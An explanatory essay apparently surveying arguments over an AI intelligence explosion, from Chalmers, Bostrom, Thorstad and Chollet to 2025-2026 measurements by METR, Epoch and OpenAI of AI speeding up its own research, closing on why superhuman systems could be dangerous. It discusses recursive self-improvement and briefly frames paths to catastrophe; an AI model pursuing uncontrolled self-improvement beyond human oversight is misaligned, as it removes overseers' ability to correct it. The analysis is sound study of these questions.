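He supports the first premise in two ways. First, the brain appears to be a machine whose parts follow physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Neither argument supplies a practical method for building such an AI. But anyone who rejects both has to make fairly strong assumptions, such as that the brain depends on a non-physical process and that evolution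 was extraordinarily lucky.

Some philosophers accept that a machine might behave like a person but deny that it would understand anything. Chalmers avoids this dispute by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. A machine that did better science than any person would change the world whether or not it understood what it was doing.

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at reproduction doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain neuron by neuron isn't extendible either, because a more accurate copy would only match the original more closely. Machine learning looks extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train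 for longer. The companies already make their new models this way, so the second premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010. A critic would have to argue that the method stops working at about the human level, which would be a strange coincidence.

The third premise is Good's argument with the missing quantity added. If the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its creators, and each system builds a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence will have grown a hundredfold after 49 generations. This result depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

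He concedes that the thesis could fail. Perhaps a 10% gain leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Then the process never stops, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Both sequences begin with a 10% step, so an observer can't tell from the first step which one is under way.

Chalmers's positive evidence for proportionality is thin. He points out that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person meant that Turing could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it can't be used to predict what would happen after dozens of rounds of improvement. He also thinks many of Turing's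 contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems, which suggests that greater intelligence doesn't always bring greater design ability.

Chalmers thinks that if an intelligence explosion does not happen, the most likely reason is that people, or the machines, decide against it. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, the consensus was that the government would not try to prevent such AI, because that would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

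None of this shows that AI will surpass people soon. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, although he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Earlier, bolder predictions were wrong. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted a singularity, meaning an intelligence explosion, by 2021, though he later dropped the estimate. These failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they don't show that AI will never surpass people.

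### How fast could it go?

Chalmers's "within decades" covers both a gradual change and an abrupt one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to be more precise in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Thorstad sets it out, Bostrom's account uses two quantities. Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving AI, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort that one more unit of improvement takes. The speed of progress is the first divided by the second:

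rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

While people do the research to improve AI, research effort grows only as fast as companies can hire and fund them. Once AI does much of the research, every gain in its intelligence also adds to that effort. Progress then speeds up unless further improvement gets harder just as quickly.

Bostrom suggests that making an AI more intelligent might even become easier as its intelligence grows. In his model, the effort put into improving the AI grows in proportion to its intelligence, while recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it further, falls in inverse proportion to its intelligence. On these assumptions, the first doubling takes seven and a half months. The AI is a thousand times as intelligent as at the start just before month 18, when the equation gives an infinite value.

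Bostrom expects recalcitrance to fall because he supposes that the capacity of AI systems has been doubling about every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad shows that the effort was far from constant. According to the economic research he cites, the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up the pace only by spending far more labour and money. Better chips also don't make a computer proportionally more intelligent. Bostrom's division is still useful for thinking about speed, but the history he appeals to gives little support for the 18-month explosion.

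### The growth equation

A single equation can express most of this disagreement. Let I stand for the intelligence of the best AI system and t for time:

dI/dt = c · I^r

The left side is the speed at which intelligence grows. The constant c sets the general pace, and the exponent r determines how strongly the present level of intelligence affects further growth. In Bostrom's terms, if effort rises in proportion to intelligence, r is 1 when the difficulty of improvement stays constant, below 1 when the difficulty rises, and above 1 when it falls.

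This example sets c = 1 and starts intelligence at 1. The units are arbitrary, so one unit of time could be a month or a decade.

- With r = 0.5, the solution is I = (1 + t/2)². Intelligence grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.
- With r = 1, the solution is I = e^t, which is exponential growth. Every doubling takes the same time, about 0.69 units.
- With r = 2, the solution is I = 1/(1 − t). The first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter and the next an eighth. These times add up to 1, so intelligence becomes infinite at t = 1.

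| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | about 22,000 | no value |

Any r above 1 produces infinity at time 1/(r − 1). This takes one unit of time when r = 2 and 100 units when r = 1.01. So the dispute over an intelligence explosion is largely about whether r is above 1, and how long it stays there.

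The curves also look very similar at first. At t = 0.5 the slowest has reached 1.56 and the exponential 1.65, a difference that a rough measure of intelligence could easily miss. By t = 10 the exponential is about 600 times as high. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, argues that measurements over a limited period can neither establish nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the equation.

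Nothing guarantees that r stays the same, either. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model that projected an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations now expects the total to level off at around 11 billion. Researchers who use such equations for AI generally take a prediction of infinite intelligence as a sign that something the model leaves out will limit growth first, though perhaps only after intelligence has grown enormously.

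### What bottlenecks would change

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI developers work in rounds. They have an idea, test it, train a model and use that model in the next round. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of one round the generation time, and shows that growth can't become infinite by any fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

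An older argument by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff relies on this shrinking. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years and that AI running on them then takes over designing them. The next doubling takes one year, since the designers now think twice as fast, the one after that takes six months, and so on, until the speed becomes infinite after four years. But a chip factory doesn't get built faster because its designers think faster. A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades to develop, and training a large model takes months. AI can rewrite some of the software around a model in seconds, but according to the paper, that kind of improvement will probably run out quickly if nothing else changes.

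A minimum generation time prevents growth from becoming infinite in a finite time, but growth can still be very fast. For example, if each round adds the square of the current level, which is the step-by-step version of r = 2, a level that starts at 1 rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. At three months per round, this takes fifteen months. In the paper's favoured scenario, which is milder, growth accelerates while AI takes over the research and the rounds get shorter, then settles into a fast exponential once they can't get any shorter, and finally levels off.

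Limited compute can also slow progress, because even an AI researcher with a thousand good ideas needs chips to test them. Thorstad illustrates the effect with a calculation about algorithms. If nine-tenths of a process can be made faster and the rest can't, the whole process can never run more than ten times faster, however much the nine-tenths speeds up.

That is a serious objection to the more extreme models, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of progress into one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the same factor and concludes that research could become dangerously fast even if the shape of the curve never changed. Whether this counts as "sudden" depends on whether one compares it with Bostrom's days and months or with the time a legislature needs to pass a law.

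### Thorstad: good ideas get harder to find

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he denies that there is good reason to expect it to keep improving rapidly until it is thousands of times more intelligent. His main comparison is with fishing in a pond, where the first fish are near the surface and easy to fool, while later ones are deeper, warier and slower to catch. Research also tends to get harder as the easier discoveries are made. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. In the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

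Replacing human researchers with AI would not replenish the supply of easy discoveries, because the difficulty lies in the problem, whoever is working on it. Even a slight decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. Thorstad adds that performance has improved far more slowly than hardware. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power produced roughly linear improvements. He thinks that a claim as extraordinary as the intelligence explosion needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders have mostly offered possibilities.

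The growth models that economists use suggest an answer. In the version that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets out, β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra researchers help. λ equals 1 if twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and it is lower if they duplicate one another's work. With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − β, which is always below 1. But when AI does the research, a program that runs twice as efficiently lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. That adds λ to the exponent:

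r = 1 + λ − β

So r can exceed 1 even though ideas keep getting harder to find, as long as extra researchers help more than the growing difficulty hurts. With the invented values λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, r is 1.2 and growth is explosive. If β is 0.9 instead, r falls to 0.7, which is too low for explosive growth.

This shows that Thorstad's evidence on drugs and crops can't settle the matter alone. He could still be right, because the values of λ and β for AI research are uncertain. The model also assumes that AI can do research as well as a person, and it has no separate term for the computing power that experiments use. The explosion it describes is in efficiency, which yields more AI workers of the same ability rather than more intelligent ones.

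Thorstad's point about chess is weaker than it looks, because chess ratings use the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. Each fixed gain in points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by a fixed amount, so a program that gains points at a steady rate improves its odds exponentially. This objection doesn't obviously apply to weather forecasting or protein folding, where Thorstad found the same pattern.

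If Thorstad is right, AI probably won't surpass people suddenly. His argument weakens the claim that AI will surpass people soon, but only for forecasts that rely on an intelligence explosion for the last part of the progress. It barely affects the claim that AI can do so at all, and he says he is not trying to prove that an explosion is physically impossible. Growth can also slow without hitting a ceiling. In the table, when r = 0.5, improvement gets steadily harder, but intelligence still reaches 36 times its starting level.

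### Chollet: intelligence depends on its surroundings

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, thinks the whole idea of a mind improving itself is mistaken. Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded under another name, published the reply.

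According to Chollet, a person's intelligence comes from a brain, a body, an upbringing, other people, and the books, tools and institutions of a civilisation. Children who grow up without human culture don't develop normal human intelligence, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago had little civilisation to draw on. People with extraordinarily high IQs also don't have extraordinary control over the world, as they would if brainpower alone were decisive. So improving only an AI's "brain" would achieve little, like speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory. Civilisation has also been improving its own problem-solving for centuries, yet in Chollet's view science has advanced at a steady pace while using far more people and money. He says physics progressed about as much from 1950 to 2000 as in the previous fifty years.

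Yudkowsky agrees that every mind depends on its environment, but he denies that this sets a low limit on intelligence. Chimpanzees depend on their environment too, yet humans became far more capable than chimpanzees. He also argues that differences between people are a poor guide to what is possible, because all human brains have nearly the same design. The cleverest chimpanzee is a similarly poor guide to what primates can do, since humans are primates and have reached the Moon.

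His best example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Human mastery of Go fit Chollet's description, since players had built it up over generations through teachers and recorded games. AlphaGo Zero used no human games and surpassed that knowledge in three days.

Chollet also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He takes this to mean that there is no general intelligence, only intelligence for particular problems. Yudkowsky replies that the average includes worlds without patterns, and people don't live in one. He compares ways of predicting a coin. One predictor always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and poor for most others. Another uses Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of another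 head at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. It soon does nearly as well on the 73% coin and adapts to other coins too. A person can also notice a repeating pattern, such as one head followed by two tails, where Laplace's rule would only estimate the chance of heads at about a third. In any world that contains patterns, each of these predictors is more general than the one before.

The theorem doesn't help Chollet much, but his point about surroundings still partly holds. Go is an unusually favourable case because the rules are complete, a game takes almost no resources to play, and the winner is always clear at the end. An AI testing whether a drug works has to wait for cells or patients to respond. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that much recent progress came from training on tasks with automatically checkable answers, and that performance may level off where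 no such check exists. Yudkowsky himself expects a lack of new experiments to slow progress somewhat. He imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but have no new physics or biology experiments, and guesses that progress might speed up only fiftyfold.

Chollet objects to the claim that the change will be sudden. He accepts that AI will surpass individual humans, and writes that civilisation as a whole "will create superhuman AI", though over a very long time. He disagrees with the companies about how soon this will happen, and with Good about whether superhuman AI could then outdo its makers by designing something even greater.

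### The objection that intelligence is not one scale

The growth equation represents intelligence as a single number, but there may be no such number. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are countless goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. One scoring system might give a machine 3.56, while an equally reasonable one gives it a very different score. In practice, people give more weight to tasks that humans are good at, and humans would score badly if the weights favored what dolphins are good at.

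The two philosophers expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks, subhuman at others, and prone to errors that few people would make. Current models fit this description fairly well, since one of them can lead a test of commercially valuable work and be poor at software engineering. If intelligences can't be ranked in a single order, a graph of intelligence rising exponentially has no quantity to plot on its vertical axis. The objection applies to all four claims, because each uses the word "surpass".

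*We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies that the argument doesn't need a precise scale, because intelligence has to exist only in the fuzzy way that most concepts do. People can truthfully say that humans are more intelligent than mice without giving either a score. Such comparisons work well when the gap is huge and one side has most of the advantages. They work less well near the human level, where AI is ahead in some respects and behind in others, so there may never be a particular day on which AI surpasses people.

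Chalmers anticipated the problem and restated his argument without general intelligence. The new version requires an ability, perhaps programming, that lets systems with more of it build systems with more still. It also requires a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as doing science or waging war. If the link holds, all these abilities grow explosively together, and the argument doesn't require combining them into a single score.

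Whether it holds is an open question, and Chalmers thinks the answer may differ from one ability to another. A machine that becomes very good at programming might gain little wisdom. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's picture also raises a practical difficulty for the restated argument, because designing better AI takes more than programming. Someone has to choose which experiments are worth running and notice when a result is too good to be true. If a strange intelligence is weak at one of those tasks, people have to keep doing it, and the speed at which they work limits progress. But an AI could remain very bad at many other tasks, including some that a child can do, without slowing the process.

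## Do the measurements of 2025 and 2026 support the argument?

For an intelligence explosion to happen, AI must be good enough to do research, and research must get faster as a result. There is far more public evidence about AI's ability to do research than about whether research is getting faster. Anyone can test a released model, but nearly everything known about the speed of research comes from inside the companies, which decide what to disclose.

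### How long a task can an AI finish?

Most tests of AI don't stay useful for long. Models soon answer nearly every question, someone writes a harder test, and nobody can compare the new scores with the old ones. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed getting round this by putting every task on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to do it. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR got these times by hiring programmers and timing them. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the original tasks ranged from single steps that take a person a few seconds to research problems that can take an expert eight hours.

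METR has a model attempt the tasks and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs, the curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

The number h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The exponent k determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Task length is the time a person would need, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish or fail a five-hour task in minutes.

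Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most jobs, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the standard rises. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at the end of 2025 but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply a k of about 0.58. If the same curve held for shorter tasks, the model would succeed 90% of the time only on tasks of under seven minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven seconds. The curve probably isn't that accurate at the extremes, but it shows that the tasks the model can do dependably are far shorter than five hours.

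The curve also explains why the measure becomes unreliable for the best models. Because k is so low, success declines slowly as tasks get longer, so an error of ten percentage points in the measured success rate near 50% doubles or halves the horizon. The researcher Shashwat Goel counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, so one or two lucky passes could cause an error that large. METR's upper limit for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, which it attributed to limited data. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is beyond anything METR has tested. Longer tasks would fix this, but they require paying experts to spend days on each one.

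In the original study, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Featured Research* summarises later work on nine other benchmarks, including mathematics, robotics and self-driving, where the horizon grew at broadly similar rates, so the growth is not limited to programming. But the length of the horizon differs greatly between kinds of task. A model with a horizon of hours in software may have a horizon of only minutes in work that involves clicking around a screen.

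In 2025, Second Thoughts objected that people were reading the trend as a prediction of AGI within five years. It argued that the study was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. That was a fair reading of the seven-month trend, but it depended on the trend not getting steeper.

### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on which the leading models are now almost level, avoids relying on one set of tasks. It combines many tests by estimating a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each test. The expected score is

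score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a measures how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Because models take overlapping sets of tests, Epoch can compare an old model with a new one even if the two never took the same test.

However, the index measures performance on a set of tests, not an amount of intelligence. If it rises twice as fast as before, models' scores are improving twice as fast, but the models are not necessarily twice as useful. The tests also tend to cover work that a computer can mark.

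An April 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. People invented that technique, so progress can speed up sharply without feedback from AI to AI research. A steeper curve alone is therefore poor evidence of the self-improvement that the explosion argument depends on.

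Revenue growth has also accelerated, with a similar complication. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd estimated in May 2026 that the frontier companies' combined revenue had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total revenue grows faster as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's growth rate increases. If four-fifths of the revenue grows 3.5-fold and the rest tenfold, the total grows 4.8-fold. If half grows at each rate, the total grows 6.75-fold.

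### What agents still do badly

High average scores hide how uneven a model's abilities are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this unevenness "strange intelligence", while Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) use the word "jagged" in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. The weaknesses that matter for an intelligence explosion are models' weaknesses at doing AI research, and OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on these.

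In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no success rate. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output.

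OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, reported how often agents complete tasks on their own. From March to October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did much better at some kinds of work than others. The table includes two more figures from the same report, as cited in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

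| Kind of work at OpenAI | Tasks that agents completed alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models | 25% |

These are large gains for seven months, but they don't fully support the intern claim. An agent that fails at about two-thirds of the tasks that take most of a working day will probably fail at a larger share of those that take several days. OpenAI can still truthfully say that its system can do such tasks, since it sometimes does.

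The rise may also be partly an artefact. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If researchers learned what agents are good at and gave them more of those tasks, agents would succeed more often without any improvement in the model. Researchers may equally have begun to delegate harder work, in which case the figures understate the improvement.

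The agents contribute least to choosing what to do. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents struggle with research judgement and experiment planning, and that work they present as finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

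OpenAI's agents can't tell which experiments are worth running, a weakness that would keep people involved in the research. But one OpenAI researcher told the company he had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

### Do people work faster with AI?

An agent that fails at half its tasks can still speed up research if people can spot the failures with little effort. To test whether AI tools speed up work, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers in early 2025 and randomly allowed or forbade the tools on each of 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The programmers expected AI to make them about 24% faster. It made them slower, but afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

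METR (2026) gives the slowdown as 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. It also reports a later round with newer tools, in which developers returning from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took an estimated 4% less. Both intervals include zero. METR thinks the tools probably did speed developers up by then, perhaps by much more than the estimates suggest, because the experiment tended to miss the developers and tasks that gained most. Developers who rely heavily on AI don't want to give it up for half their tasks, so the experiment becomes harder to run as the tools improve.

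Surveys are easier to run than experiments and produce much bigger numbers. METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The 2025 experiment had given METR good reason to doubt these answers. METR (2026) was similarly sceptical of Anthropic's staff survey in May, concluding that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people are poor judges of their own speed-up.

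METR has also developed a measure that compares what agents and people cost for the same work. The Decoder points out that this measure, too, provides a lot of information about what AI can do alone but very little about how much it speeds up human researchers.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best evidence on the speed of research comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave METR internal test scores, data on training and computing, and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times.

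The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, the company was making about two years of progress in one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) puts METR's estimate at about 80% of the increase in speed. METR describes that estimate as very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

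The staff gave far higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, those who used the best internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Still, a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. If AI made 55% of the work twelve times as fast and did not speed up the rest, the whole would take about half as long. The other 45% would take up about nine-tenths of the new total.

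The figure of 1.9 could be too high, partly because the index covers tasks with checkable answers, on which training works best. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. If that baseline was 20% below a normal pace, the corrected ratio would be about 1.5. METR says it may instead have underestimated the acceleration, partly because some growth rates showed signs of rising again shortly before it finished its analysis.

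Readers cannot weigh these possibilities because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to say so and to publish its overall conclusions. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR runs on donations and takes no payment for such work, though the companies give it access to their models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said many of its conclusions matched his own.

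Anthropic's estimates had been climbing towards METR's. According to Benzinga (2026), its August risk report put research at well above its old pace but not yet at double, and Anthropic was less confident in this judgement than before because its tests were getting too easy for the models. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the acceleration at a factor of 1.5 or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. Mowshowitz reports both figures in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

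Whether the true figure is nearer 1.7 or 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to research, provided AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. She thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and saw only the public version. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

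OpenAI's figures suggest that heavy use of agents is not enough to double the pace of progress. By October its typical researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days every day, up from half a day in May. Yet iXBT reports that on the company's internal version of the Epoch index, frontier models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 17% faster than Epoch's public estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Anthropic had earlier put its own trend at around 13.6 points a year, and 1.9 times that is about 26.

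The comparison is rough because the companies measured different periods and may have used different versions of the index. OpenAI's agents also did much of their work in the last few months, perhaps too late to affect the scores. Until someone explains the difference in scores, though, METR's result is evidence about one company rather than the industry.

### Would the acceleration feed on itself?

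The argument depends on whether the exponent in the growth equation is above 1. METR instead estimated how fast the curve is rising now, and a doubling of research speed does not by itself amount to an explosion.

This leaves a lot open, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that the most recent progress, which would have taken two years at the old speed, doubled the speed of research.

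- If every further two years' worth doubles the speed again, the next portion takes twelve months, the one after that six, then three. The total approaches 24 months, and the speed grows without limit.
- If each doubling needs twice as much progress as the last, the next one needs four years' worth, which takes 24 months at twice the old speed. The one after that needs eight years' worth at four times the old speed, which is 24 months again. Research then doubles in speed every two years, which is still fast but has no end date.
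- If the doubling was a single benefit of switching to AI tools, research stays at twice the old speed. After 24 months it has produced four years' worth of progress.

One doubling is consistent with all three. Cotra claims that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and she states that this depends on the acceleration compounding.

METR looked for obstacles and found no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would block further progress within twelve months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because it changed its mind about particular bottlenecks several times as it received more information. Its interviewees said that research was speeding up mainly because AI assisted them, and that AI made few contributions entirely alone. As long as that is so, people are the slowest part of the process, and their speed doesn't double every time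 the models improve. However, METR saw some signs that AI working alone would soon matter more.

METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, because research normally has diminishing returns. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI timelines, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. If METR is right, even careful people who worried about an intelligence explosion underestimated how soon AI would start to help.

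### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he lists several ways it could fail. He also quotes an estimate by Todd, who extended Anthropic's internal figures and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by year's end. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

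These dates are close together but refer to different events. OpenAI's planned researcher would work under human supervision, so the company could meet its target without full recursive self-improvement, in which people have no role. Todd's extrapolation concerns the share of work that AI leads within one company. OpenAI's target also differs from a forecast because the company can direct staff and money towards meeting it.

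All three dates are close to those in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI becomes a better programmer than any person in March 2027, takes over AI research that summer and is superintelligent by the end of the year. Mowshowitz thinks METR's result puts the real world several months ahead of the scenario. *AI 2027* has been a reasonable guide to the past eighteen months, but its most dramatic claims are about the months after automation, which nobody has yet observed.

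Academic researchers used to give much later dates, and their answers varied greatly with the question. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view, and it is a reason to distrust any single date from a survey.

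Forecasts based on company data are consistent and up to date, but they extend a trend that began about a year ago on tests whose answers a machine can check.

### What the sceptics have right

Yann LeCun has argued for years that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. He expects machines to reach that level by learning how the world works from video and experience, so that they can predict the results of their actions and plan. He has also offered a mathematical reason to doubt language models. If a model has a small chance e of going wrong with each word, the chance that all n words are correct is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 words is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 words is almost never correct.

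This calculation largely fails for models that can check and repair their own work, because it assumes that errors are permanent. METR's figures for Opus 4.5 don't fit it either. If errors accumulated at a constant rate, a model that succeeds half the time on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about an hour and a half. The actual figure was 27 minutes. The model failed at some quite short tasks, which suggests that the kind of task mattered at least as much as its length.

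LeCun's broader objection is still open. The time horizon, the Epoch index and the OpenAI figures mostly cover work that happens on a computer and leaves a checkable result. We can't tell from them whether the same methods will produce a machine that understands physical settings such as a kitchen or a laboratory bench. This matters a great deal for the claim that AI will surpass people in general, though it may not matter much for an intelligence explosion, because AI research also happens mostly on computers.

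Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of neural networks, wrote in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall". He argued that such systems are unreliable, especially in situations unlike their training, and that making them larger would not fix this. He wanted developers to combine them with explicit rules and symbols. The measured abilities of models have risen steeply since then, so if he meant that progress would stall, he was wrong. His complaint about reliability has held up better. Researchers at OpenAI still complain, four years later, about "AI slop" that they have to review closely before using it on a larger scale. Marcus also argues that developers have quietly taken his advice, since current models use ordinary programs to calculate and run code. That may be true, but the argument is that AI can surpass people, and a hybrid system that did so would confirm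 it just as well as a pure neural network would.

A third kind of sceptic accepts that models are improving but doubts that AI is the reason. The public record gives this view some support. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.7 only about one point above its old trend line, while Claude Mythos Preview, which came out earlier, was nearly six points above it. One model well above the line could be a lucky jump. Mowshowitz never believed this interpretation but concedes that it was a valid reading of the released models. The case against it depends largely on three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Once such models are public, outside testers can score them to see whether the steeper trend holds.

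## Why would systems smarter than people be dangerous?

An AI could outperform people at every intellectual task without harming anyone, for example if it only answered questions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that the danger depends on what a system can do, what its operators allow it to do, who uses it and which safeguards surround it. A dangerous system doesn't have to be conscious or hostile. But each step towards a catastrophe needs its own argument, because evidence that one step is likely isn't evidence for the whole path.

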